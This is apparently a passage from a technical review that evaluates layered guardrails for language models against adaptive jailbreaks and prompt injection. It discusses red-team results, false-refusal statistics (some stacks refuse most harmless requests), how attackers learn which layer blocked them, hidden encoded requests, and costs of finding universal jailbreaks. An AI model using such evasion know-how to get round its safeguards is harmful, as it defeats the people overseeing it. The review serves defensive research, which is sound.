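The pipeline is still 33 points above the chance baseline, so its advantage can't come entirely from the wrappers. But its false-positive rate is now 3.5 times the rule engine's. The test also still includes many texts from the semantic stage's reference set. Among unwrapped attacks, the pipeline caught 92.41% of those in the reference set and 83.18% of the others.

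The pipeline probably finds many attacks that the rule engine misses. It is unknown how much better it would perform at the same false-positive rate on texts its developers had not used.

### The NeMo Guardrails proxy

A second test comes closer to a matched false-positive rate. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that helps security staff respond to alerts. The model reads log entries that an attacker can partly control, so an entry may contain instructions meant for the model. The researchers placed a proxy built with NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source toolkit, between the application and the model.

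The proxy checks the input and the output, using a separate language model call for each, and refuses requests unrelated to security work. The test used 200 adversarial entries and 1,000 ordinary log lines. When asked to classify each entry without the proxy, the model caught 50 of the 200 adversarial entries (25.0%) with no false positives. The model and proxy together caught 189 (94.5%) and wrongly blocked one ordinary line, a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

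Random flagging can't explain this gain, because enough of it to raise the unprotected model's false-positive rate to 0.1% would add less than 0.1 points of recall. But the test provides little evidence about whether several layers help, because the input check made all 189 catches. The output check looks mainly for personal data and details of the company's systems, and it added nothing to recall.

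The comparison is therefore closer to a test of two ways of asking a model to classify text. The input check is instructed to separate log entries that describe an attack from those that contain commands, and to flag encoded content. Better instructions may account for most of the gain. For example, the unprotected model caught 2 of 15 encoded entries, while the input check caught all 15.

The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because one false alarm in 1,000 lines is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.56% (95% interval). The harmless lines came from ordinary system logs, while the adversarial entries contained requests from public collections of harmful prompts. A check that flagged any request written in English might separate the two quite well. The attacks also did not adapt to the proxy.

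### Delay

The proxy raised the median delay from 0.31 seconds to 14.14 seconds, and the slowest 5% of requests took more than 27 seconds. Most of this delay falls on legitimate traffic. If the input check blocks a request, the proxy returns a fixed refusal after about half a second. A request that passes typically takes 10 to 15 seconds because it needs three model calls in a row, for the input check, the answer and the output check.

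Three calls of half a second each would take 1.5 seconds, so the number of calls doesn't explain the delay. Koutidis and colleagues attribute the rest to preparing a prompt and generating text in each call. They also ran the whole system on a single Apple computer. In earlier tests by Kumar and colleagues, NeMo Guardrails with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini averaged 0.7 to 1.0 seconds, so the toolkit doesn't always take 14 seconds.

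Koutidis and colleagues tried two cheaper checks in front of the proxy.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | Model calls per request | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proxy | 94.5% | 0.10% | 3.00 | 14.14 s |
| Fixed text filter, then proxy | 95.0% | 0.10% | 2.88 | 14.11 s |
| Small model as gate, then proxy | 58.0% | 0.00% | 1.15 | 0.18 s |

The fixed filter reverses four kinds of text disguise, the same four the testers used to produce 50 of the attacks. It caught all 50 by itself, but the proxy had missed only one of them, so adding the filter caught only one more attack. The filter hardly changed the delay because most requests contain no disguise and still go through the proxy.

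A gate that is much weaker than the detector behind it saves time only by lowering recall. As the gate, the small model made the system about 78 times faster by sending only suspicious requests to the proxy, but it missed many attacks, which the proxy then never examined. When the researchers had the proxy check the requests the small model had passed, recall returned to 95.0%, but the average number of calls rose to 3.64, more than with the proxy alone.

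The texts that CASCADE delays are mostly attacks. The rule engine took a median of 0.63 milliseconds per text, and the pipeline without Llama 3 about 12 milliseconds. Adding Llama 3 raised the median to only 34 milliseconds but the average to 834, because Llama 3 examined about a third of the texts and took 2.5 seconds for each.

The audit's counts imply that Llama 3 examined only 7% to 10% of the harmless texts, so the average delay would be much shorter on traffic with few attacks. The proxy's average delay would be longer on such traffic, because its quickest responses are refusals.

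Whether such a delay is acceptable depends on what it replaces. In the CASCADE test, Llama 3 ran for about 68 minutes and removed 1,492 texts from the human review queue. At one minute per text, a person would have needed nearly 25 hours to review them. The delay could be worthwhile for a queue of saved messages but not for a chatbot. Koutidis and colleagues similarly consider their proxy fast enough to support human decisions about security alerts, but too slow for login checks.

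Slower checks aren't reliably more accurate. Kumar and colleagues used several language models as judges and asked some to reason step by step before giving a verdict. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average delay on attack prompts from 2.2 to 8.6 seconds. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, rose from 0.55 to 0.77 on very long prompts, hardly changed on a set of advanced jailbreaks (0.983 and 0.988), and fell slightly on WildJailbreak, a public collection of attacks, from 0.906 to 0.895. The models are old and the researchers sell a competing guardrail, but the uneven benefit is a good reason to measure delay and accuracy together.

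### How false alarms accumulate

In a veto stack, a legitimate request gets through only if every layer passes it. If each of n layers wrongly flags a share f of legitimate requests, and their false alarms are independent, all n layers pass a share (1 − f)ⁿ. The stack's false-positive rate is therefore:

F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If seven layers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they flag 6.8%. If the errors aren't independent, the total can range from 1%, when all the layers flag the same requests, to 7%, when no two layers flag the same one. To keep the total at 1% with independent errors, each layer could wrongly flag only about 0.14% of harmless requests.

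*CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, applies this calculation to seven layers. Using estimated rates from earlier research, it gets a combined rate of 7.8%, which it calls unacceptable for a public service. It proposes that some layers no longer block requests by themselves. A flag from one of them would only raise a running risk score, and the system would refuse once the score was high enough. This brings the estimated rate below a 3% target, but the figures come from a model, not from tests on real requests.

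The formula covers layers that only block. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack in which some layers also change the prompt or the reply. They counted false refusals for each layer and for the full stack. The table shows the results with Vicuna-7B as the protected model.

| | JailbreakBench harmless requests (100) | OR-Bench requests (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna with no guardrail | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | 8% | 16% |
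| Token-anomaly statistic | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% | 17% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 20% | 31% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 39% | 86% |
| Prediction from combining single-layer results | 60% | 90% |
| Prediction if layers refused independently | 81% | 97% |
| Assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

The 60% prediction counts every request that at least one layer refused when tested alone. The full stack refused all of those requests and 23 others. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions between layers. The refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator both change how the model answers, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

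The 81% predicted for independent layers is close to the measured 83%, partly because of how the study counted refusals. Each layer's rate includes the 8% of requests that Vicuna refuses without any guardrail, so multiplying the rates counts those refusals seven times. Counting them once, and treating only the additional refusals as independent, lowers the prediction to about 68%. The full stack's measured rate is well above that, so independent false alarms alone probably can't account for it.

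On OR-Bench, the stack answered only 2 of 400 harmless requests. With the more cautious Llama-2 as the protected model, it refused every request in both sets. Both sets consist of harmless requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, so these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. But a company whose customers ask about sensitive subjects could find a stack like this unusable.

The guard model accounted for most of the attacks blocked in these tests, but by itself it also refused 26% of the legitimate JailbreakBench requests. Adding the other six layers raised that to 83%. Removing the guard model hardly helped legitimate users, because the other six layers still refused 82% of their requests.

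Tuning each layer to a low false-positive rate did not prevent this. Four of the layers used thresholds meant to block 1% of ordinary instructions, so together they should block at most about 4% of similar traffic. The middle-layer probe exceeded its target rate on both sets of harmless requests. The early-layer probe blocked 7% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests but only 1% of OR-Bench's. Developers need to check thresholds on their company's own legitimate traffic, and then check the assembled stack.

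False alarms also stop automated systems from finishing legitimate work. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, an agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks without a guardrail. Completion fell to 59.20% with Llama Guard at the perception stage, where it rarely raised false alarms, and to 45.15% with EMBGuard, which checked plans and had a false-positive rate of 26.76%.

### What reviewers would receive

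In the CASCADE test, 95% of the texts that the pipeline flagged were attacks. That figure depends on the mix of texts, because about 70% of the whole test set consisted of attacks. If attacks make up a share p of traffic, recall is r and the false-positive rate is f, the share of flagged requests that are attacks is:

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a company receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. The table applies the rates from the two tests to this traffic. The tests used different attacks, so the table doesn't show which system is better.

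| | Attacks flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE rule engine | 61 | about 60,500 | 0.10% |
| CASCADE pipeline | 95 | about 117,000 | 0.08% |
| NeMo Guardrails proxy | 94 or 95 | about 1,000 | 8.6% |

The CASCADE pipeline sent 155 of the 1,521 harmless texts in its test, or 10.2%, to human review. At that rate, reviewers would receive about 102,000 legitimate requests a day along with 94 attacks. If each took a minute to read, the company would need more than 200 people working eight-hour days. Reviewers would see about 10% of this traffic, compared with 68.5% of the test set, but nearly all the requests they read would be legitimate.

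The proxy's queue would be manageable, at about 18 hours of reading a day, but reviewers would still see more than ten false alarms for every attack. If the true false-positive rate were 0.56%, the upper end of the test's interval, there would be about 5,600 false alarms a day.

A system with the proxy's recall would need a false-positive rate of about one in 10,600 for half of the requests it flags to be attacks. To show with 95% confidence that a system's rate is that low, a tester would have to run it on about 32,000 independent legitimate requests without a false alarm. The CASCADE test used 1,521 harmless texts, and the proxy test used 1,000.

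## Recall when the attacker targets the assembled stack

Yang tested layers on a fixed set of actions, and most of the adaptive searches described so far targeted one layer at a time. A real attacker faces the whole stack and can keep revising a prompt until it passes every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked their layers individually, in pairs and as assembled stacks.

### Three questions about the same layers

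Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions: whether an attacker can get the same harmful behaviours past each layer when attacking it alone, whether two layers miss the same prompt, and how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds.

Suppose layers A and B only block prompts, and an attacker wants answers to ten harmful requests. The attacker succeeds on all ten against either layer alone. The two layers together could still block anywhere from none to all ten of the requests.

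| | Requests answered past A alone and past B alone | Known prompts that both layers miss | Requests answered past the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts beat A and B, and no prompt beats both | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Different prompts beat A and B, but a new search finds prompts that beat both | 10 of 10 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| The same ten prompts beat both layers | 10 of 10 | 10 | 10 of 10 |

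The results against single layers are identical in all three rows, so they can't predict either of the other columns. The layers in the top two rows share no misses on the known prompts, yet the pair stops everything in one row and nothing in the other. The bottom two rows have the same result for the pair but very different numbers of shared misses.

A prompt that both layers miss will get past the pair, so shared misses set a minimum on what an attacker can achieve. That minimum is no longer guaranteed if a layer alters the text, because a prompt that beats each layer alone may fail once one layer adds an instruction that was absent when the other was tested.

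The joint-miss formula answers only the question about shared prompts.

### Six layers attacked as one stack

The guard model stops the genetic search almost by itself, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also assembled the other six layers without it. The search succeeded on 74% of attempts against Vicuna with no guardrail, and on 65% behind the best of the six layers, the perturbation aggregator.

The researchers predicted how the six would perform together by counting the behaviours on which separate searches had beaten every one of them. This gave a predicted attack success rate of 47%, but a search against the assembled stack succeeded on 57% of behaviours.

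| Stack around Vicuna | Attack success, best single layer | Attack success, predicted | Attack success, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, no guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Middle-layer and early-layer probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |
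| All seven layers | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

The six-layer stack's recall against this search was therefore at most 43%, and probably lower, because Vicuna's own refusals also stopped some attempts. If the layers had failed independently, multiplying their success rates would have given about 14%.

Going from the aggregator alone to all six layers reduced attack success by about 7 points, less than half of the 17 points expected from the single-layer results. Even this reduction is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for attack success overlap (51% to 62% for the stack and 59% to 70% for the aggregator). False refusals on JailbreakBench's harmless requests also rose from 20% to 82%.

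None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The genetic search's measured success rates were 0.3 to 2.7 points higher against the pairs, which is well within sampling error. Three pairs combined layers that made no measurable difference by themselves, and the fourth added one such layer to the aggregator. The results are therefore a good argument against adding ineffective layers, but they don't show what happens when a developer combines two effective ones.

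### The same attack repeated with no guardrail

The genetic search involves chance, so it can succeed on a behaviour in one run and fail in the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured its consistency by attacking the undefended Vicuna three times and comparing which behaviours produced a harmful response. The correlations (φ) between pairs of runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. No guardrail was present, so these correlations can come only from the attack, the behaviours, the model and the grading.

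The average φ of 0.62 serves as a control. If separate attacks on two layers succeed on similar behaviours, the overlap needs an explanation based on the layers' designs only where φ is clearly above that value. Among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five pairs exceeded the control, but by at most 0.026, about a quarter of the spread between the control's three values.

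The researchers can't attribute the shared failures to the layers' mechanisms, because the attack succeeds on much the same behaviours when there are no layers. Without this control, a correlation of 0.6 would look like strong evidence that the layers share a weakness, which the researchers had expected because every layer surrounds the same model. The results don't show that the layers fail independently, which would require φ to be near zero.

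The control doesn't depend much on the grader. The researchers graded all the responses from one run of each search twice, split those judgments into two separate groups, and took a majority within each. The two sets of labels agreed at an average φ of 0.93, so most of the variation between runs came from the attack. When the researchers replaced the grader's labels with human ones where available, the control fell to 0.59 and no pair was above it.

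The rewriting attack led to the same conclusion. Its runs against the undefended model had an average φ of 0.30, and only one of the 15 pairs exceeded that average, by 0.03.

Differences in difficulty between behaviours explain most of the overlap. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often the attack had succeeded on each behaviour with no guardrail, the average φ for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounts for 71% of the association. They also fitted a model in which difficulty was the only thing the layers shared, and it produced an average φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

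The 71% applies to one attack and one model. The same adjustment accounted for 48% of the association under the rewriting attack and 34% on Llama-2. The remaining association might come from the protected model, the benchmark or the shared grader. To test whether the protected model is responsible, researchers would need to keep the layers fixed and change the model behind them.

Yang, by contrast, found a clear difference between pairs of judges and pairs that included a rule layer. The two results are compatible because Yang's rule layer caught 87% of the dangerous actions, while the token-anomaly statistic, the closest equivalent in the seven-layer stack, blocked almost none of the optimised prompts on Vicuna. The statistic could therefore catch very few of the prompts that other layers missed.

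The six pairs that include the guard model had much lower correlations, from 0.01 to 0.11. The attack beat the guard on so few behaviours that φ could not have been high, so these low values are not evidence of diversity. With attack success rates of 3% against the guard model and 72% against the likelihood filter, the highest possible φ is about 0.11, which is what the study measured. On essentially every behaviour where the attack beat the guard, it also beat the filter.

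### Why separate attacks underpredict success

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between predicted and measured success to interactions between layers. Interactions convincingly explain the stack's extra false refusals, but chance in the search seems to explain the attack results better.

The likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic only block prompts and never alter them, and the same is true of the two probes. A prompt that passes both layers in either pair must also pass each layer alone, so with a perfect search the measured success rate could never exceed the prediction. It exceeded the prediction by about 7 points in both pairs, and interaction between the layers cannot explain this.

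A behaviour counts towards the prediction only if every separate search succeeds on it, so a single chance failure excludes it. If two searches against the undefended model each had a 74% success rate and their correlation was 0.62, both would succeed on about 67% of behaviours. The prediction would therefore be 7 points too low even with no guardrails.

Requiring six successful searches makes the problem worse. If the chance of success varies across behaviours according to a beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with the same average and correlation, six runs against the undefended model would all succeed on about 56% of behaviours. That is 18 points below the true rate for a single run. This rough calculation suggests that chance could account for all of the 10-point gap in the six-layer stack.

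Under either explanation, Alotaibi and Ahmed are right that developers shouldn't combine single-layer results into an estimate for the stack. But the gap is poor evidence that layers become weaker when assembled. A tester could reduce the bias by running several searches against each layer and counting a behaviour as reachable if any of them succeeds.

### What the layers do with the same prompts

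Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether layers miss the same prompts by giving every layer the 800 final prompts from the searches on Vicuna. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them. Vicuna's replies were therefore the same behind either layer, and φ was exactly 1 both between the two layers and between each layer and no guardrail.

The guard model was at the other extreme. It blocked 786 prompts, and about 11 of the 14 it let through produced harmful responses.

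Most of the correlations (φ) between layers depended on how much each layer changed the outcome. For 18 of the 21 pairs, the researchers could predict φ to within 0.04 by correlating each layer's results with those of the undefended model and taking the lower of the two values. The exceptions were the three pairs in which both layers strongly affected the response. A high φ in this test can therefore mean that neither layer changed the outcome much, rather than that both detect harm in the same way.

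The prompts also worked well against layers they had not been optimised for. Excluding the guard model, a search succeeded 71.7% of the time on the layer it targeted and 69.5% on the others. An attacker who had beaten one of these layers therefore needed little extra work to beat another. These results come from a single run, so how much they would vary is unknown.

### The full stack and the guard model

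When the attacker targeted the whole seven-layer stack around Vicuna, 7 of 300 attempts (2.3%) succeeded, compared with 9 of 300 (3.0%) against the guard model alone. A difference of two could easily be chance. The stack's 95% interval is about 1% to 4%.

If these were the true rates, a tester would need roughly 9,000 independent attempts against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study therefore can't show whether the other six layers improve on the guard model. It also can't rule out a useful improvement, because even halving the attack success rate against the guard model would mean only four or five fewer successful attacks.

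The six-layer test avoids this problem by leaving out the strongest layer, but it doesn't show whether other layers catch the attacks that beat a good guard model, which is what a company that already has one wants to know. The genetic search produced too few such attacks to tell.

### The test on Llama-2

On Llama-2, the full stack let nothing through. Without the guard model, the other six layers let through 6.3% of attempts, almost five times the predicted 1.3%. The refusal-priming prompt alone let through 5.3%, so the test provides no evidence that the other five layers helped.

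Chance has an even larger effect here because the attack succeeds less often and less consistently. With no guardrail, 14.7% of attempts succeeded and the average correlation between runs was 0.30. Under the same beta-distribution assumption, six undefended runs would all succeed on about 1% of behaviours. The prediction of 1.3% would therefore be unsurprising even if none of the six layers had any effect.

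The undefended rate underestimates what the attacker can do. When the search targeted the perturbation aggregator on Llama-2, it succeeded 50% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the prompts from one of these searches on the undefended model and 42% succeeded, so the search had found prompts that were much stronger in general.

The aggregator may also have increased attack success. With it in place, 53% of the same prompts succeeded, though the increase was not statistically significant, and on Vicuna the aggregator reduced attack success. It votes over altered copies of a prompt and relies on the changes to break the attack. If most copies still get an answer, the vote can replace a refusal with a harmful reply. A layer that alters the text can therefore let more attacks succeed, unlike one that only blocks.

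### The attack that the stack did not face

Alotaibi and Ahmed report no test of the rewriting attack against an assembled stack. They ran it against each layer separately and compared the results across pairs. The 2.3% success rate for the full stack on Vicuna therefore applies only to the genetic search, the attack that the guard model handles best.

Layering has its best chance of helping in the case that was not tested. Against the guard model, the genetic search succeeded 3% of the time and the rewriting attack 19%. Against the refusal-priming prompt, the rates were 75% and 7%. An attacker who could choose would do better with rewriting against the guard model and with the genetic search against the refusal-priming prompt.

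If the two layers together performed as well as the better one against each attack, neither attack would succeed more than 7% of the time, a substantial improvement on either layer alone. But the layers could interfere with each other, and an attacker might combine the two methods, so only a test against the assembled pair would show whether it performs that well.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks designed for a whole stack succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could see which component had blocked a request. The success rate was 33% when the attacker developed them without access to the target pipeline, and 0% for an ordinary attack. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), their summary of the work, recommends making every refusal look the same and take the same time, so that an attacker can't tell which component blocked a request.

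### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev (2025) argues mathematically in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt can defeat it, which seems to rule out a perfect stack. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a peer-reviewed journal published the proof in May 2026.

The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It starts with the set of prompts that a policy blocks, which Vassilev argues is infinite because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text. He then considers statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is more than n bits long". There are finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

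Suppose a checker could verify such a statement for at least one prompt, however large n is. A program could then go through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt. The program would consist of some fixed-length code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to store. If the code took 10,000 bits and n were one million, the program would be about 10,020 bits long. But it would output a prompt that supposedly requires a program of more than a million bits, a contradiction. The checker therefore can't verify any of these true statements when n is large.

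This result does not imply that an attack can succeed, because even a guardrail that blocked every prompt would satisfy all the conditions of the theorem. The statements that the checker can't verify are about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful, and they concern prompts that the policy already blocks.

The published proof therefore doesn't establish that every useful set of guardrails has a prompt that defeats it, though the claim may well be true. Vassilev also argues informally that human language offers unlimited ways to disguise a harmful request, which seems a better reason than the theorem to believe the claim.

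A second version of the theorem covers models that limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so logic does not rule out a table that lists the correct verdict for each one. But no one has the resources to build such a large table, as Vassilev recognises when he says that no organisation could test every prompt.

### What an impossibility result leaves open

Even if the claim is true, it implies almost nothing about recall. One guardrail might miss half of all attacks and another might miss one in a billion, and each would still have some prompt that defeats it. The proof contains no estimate of how common such prompts are, and Vassilev notes that it gives attackers no method for finding them.

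The cost of finding a prompt that gets past the stack matters more to a company than whether one exists. At one cent per independent attempt, a success costs $10 on average if one attempt in 1,000 works, and $100,000 if one in ten million does.

In NIST's June 2026 announcement of the proof, Vassilev says developers should aim to make new attacks cost more to find than attackers can afford. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. These measures are sensible, but they don't depend on the proof, since the adaptive tests already give good reasons for them.

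Another impossibility result does take computing power into account. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that run much faster than the model they protect. The filter must accept harmless prompts with high probability, which excludes a filter that blocks everything.

The argument uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message cryptographically so that recovering it takes a known amount of computation. A model with enough computing time can recover a harmful request hidden this way, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. If such puzzles are secure, there are models that no fast prompt filter can protect. Stacking fast filters doesn't avoid the problem if their combined running time remains well below the model's.

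Ball and colleagues constructed these models for the proof and acknowledge that the models' behaviour may be contrived. The result applies to filters outside the model, so it doesn't directly cover a probe that reads the model's activations. It rules out a general guarantee for external filters, but it doesn't predict how often any existing stack will fail.

The measured effort needed for a jailbreak varies widely between systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested, which is consistent with Vassilev's claim. But for some kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several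 hours.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, expresses the difference as a cost to the attacker. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, then estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

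FAR.AI estimates that an attack that worked in every area tested cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no such universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would probably cost more than $14,000.

These figures depend on one set of tools and apply to an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to sustained investment in layered defences, but it tested complete products, so the comparison can't separate the layers' contribution from that of the models' own refusals.

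The time and money that attacks require are encouraging evidence of how much safeguards can improve, but they don't show that any developer has reached the goal NIST describes. A well-funded attacker could afford several hours of expert work, or a little over $14,000.

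## Layer designs tested under sustained attack

Anthropic has paid outsiders to spend thousands of hours trying to break its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about which content is permitted and which is forbidden. Anthropic uses language models to turn the rules into example conversations, then trains the classifiers on them. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new training data.

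### The input and output pair of 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) described the original version. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked only the model's reply. After every token, the second classifier estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful, and it stopped the reply once the estimate passed a threshold.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get answers to ten weapons questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody submitted an attack that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but a software fault had let participants see up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the reply. Cunningham and colleagues later found other bugs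 of this kind and concluded that failures in the surrounding software can defeat even a perfect classifier.

The prototype refused far more than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained new classifiers to block chemical-weapons information and tested them automatically on jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data. The guarded model refused more than 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The strong result against human attackers came from the prototype, not from this system with its tolerable refusal rate.

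The 95% block rate counts the model's own refusals as well as the classifiers' blocks. Without classifiers, 86% of the attempts got past the model, and with them fewer than 5% did. If the classifiers only add blocks, their recall was at least 94% on the attempts that the model alone would not have refused. This is a good result, but the attempts were fixed in advance and were not adapted to the new classifiers.

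### Checking the reply together with the prompt

Further testing at Anthropic exposed two weaknesses in the pair of classifiers. Some attacks hid the request from the input classifier, and others produced replies that looked harmless to the output classifier, which hadn't seen the prompt.

Such attacks reduce the model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this type. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get a wrong answer, which a grader will miss if it checks only whether the model complied. Cunningham and colleagues are only partly reassured by this, because the loss varied so much between the two attacks that others might preserve more of the model's ability.

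The January 2026 design replaces the pair with the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. Anthropic then reduced the computation it needed, first by adding a small first-stage classifier and later by replacing that first stage with a probe. Paid attackers tested each system on eight weapons questions. The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that got the model to answer at least six of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

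| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output pair, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the top and bottom systems had the same underlying rate, the newer one would still come out ahead by at least this much about 15% of the time. The evidence for the exchange design as a whole is stronger. The three systems that use it had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a difference that large from the old pair would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. However, Anthropic also changed the protected model, four of the eight questions and the rewards between tests,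 so the design may not explain all of the improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their rebuilt version of the old pair refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement doesn't come from the new design. The 0.05% also includes any genuine attacks in the traffic, and nobody has reported how many there were.

### What 1,736 hours of attacks measured

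The newest system, guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, with rewards of up to $35,000. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. No attack drew answers to all eight questions with even half the full detail, so the successful attacker must have got six or seven.

One vulnerability in 198,000 queries does not mean the classifiers missed one attack in 198,000. An attacker who gets five complete answers has found no high-risk vulnerability by this definition, although the system has failed five times. The queries also include repeated attempts, unfinished ideas and requests that Claude would have refused without a classifier. To measure recall, the researchers would have to decide which exchanges were attacks and count how many of those the classifiers flagged.

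The vulnerability count suits the danger Anthropic is concerned about. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person without expertise would need many detailed, reliable answers to build a weapon, so an attack that works on one question gives limited help. The count would be a poor measure for a harm that needs only one answer, such as a leaked password.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, but if attackers found them at a constant rate, that result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with one about every 580 hours. A company or a government could easily pay for that much work. Attackers also differ in skill. The paid participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

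Anthropic ran these tests itself, chose the questions and graded the answers with language models. Outside organisations also attacked versions of the system, but the paper does not report their results separately. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The evidence for combining a probe with a classifier comes from a separate, static test. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, none of them by people whose other exchanges were in the training data. The probe and a small classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than two classifiers did together. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Yang similarly found that a judge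 model works better combined with a rule layer than with another judge.

The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges they used to test it, which inflates the result. The effect is probably small, since equal weights did nearly as well. The correlation between scores also doesn't measure the correlation between failures. In live use, the probe's misses still limit the cascade's recall.

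### An output filter for known secrets

Some harms are simple enough for ordinary code to recognise. In the experiments on secrets hidden in a chatbot's instructions, Deep and colleagues tested an output filter that runs outside the model, compares each reply with the instructions, and blocks any that contain text copied from them.

The filter alone prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks, spread over three runs of 500 rounds. A stack of all the defences, filter included, also leaked nothing. (The paper gives 15,000 as the total for both systems, but three runs of 5,000 attacks on each would make 30,000.)

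Each of the other defences eventually broke, with severity reaching at least 0.9, the score for revealing all three secrets together. An input check that combined fixed patterns with a language model lasted 39 rounds. Four defences that relied on the chatbot to follow extra instructions lasted between 49 and 277 rounds.

Deep and colleagues then stacked these five defences without the output filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but none revealed a complete secret: the worst leak scored 0.10, and one complete secret scores 0.30. This is some of the better evidence for layering under adaptive attack, since each defence failed within 277 rounds on its own, but together they kept the secrets for 500. But it comes from a single run, which may have ended before a sudden severe leak like those that broke the single defences. The stack also included the input check, so the result can't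 be attributed entirely to the defences that relied on the chatbot.

The output filter's perfect record shows that its code worked and that no attack on the model could switch it off. It doesn't show that the secrets were safe, because the filter and the scoring check for almost the same thing. A reply counts as a leak if it contains a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words from the instructions. The filter blocks replies that contain text from those instructions, so it would almost always have blocked any reply that would have scored above zero. A reply that reworded or encoded a secret would pass the filter and also score zero, a gap that Deep and colleagues acknowledge.

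Even with a better scoring method, protecting secrets would be a favourable test for guardrails, because the developer knows the exact text to protect, the list is short, and a harmless reply has little reason to contain a password. A model can phrase weapons instructions in too many ways to list. Yang's rule layer, which missed more than half of the unfamiliar cloud actions, falls somewhere between these two cases.

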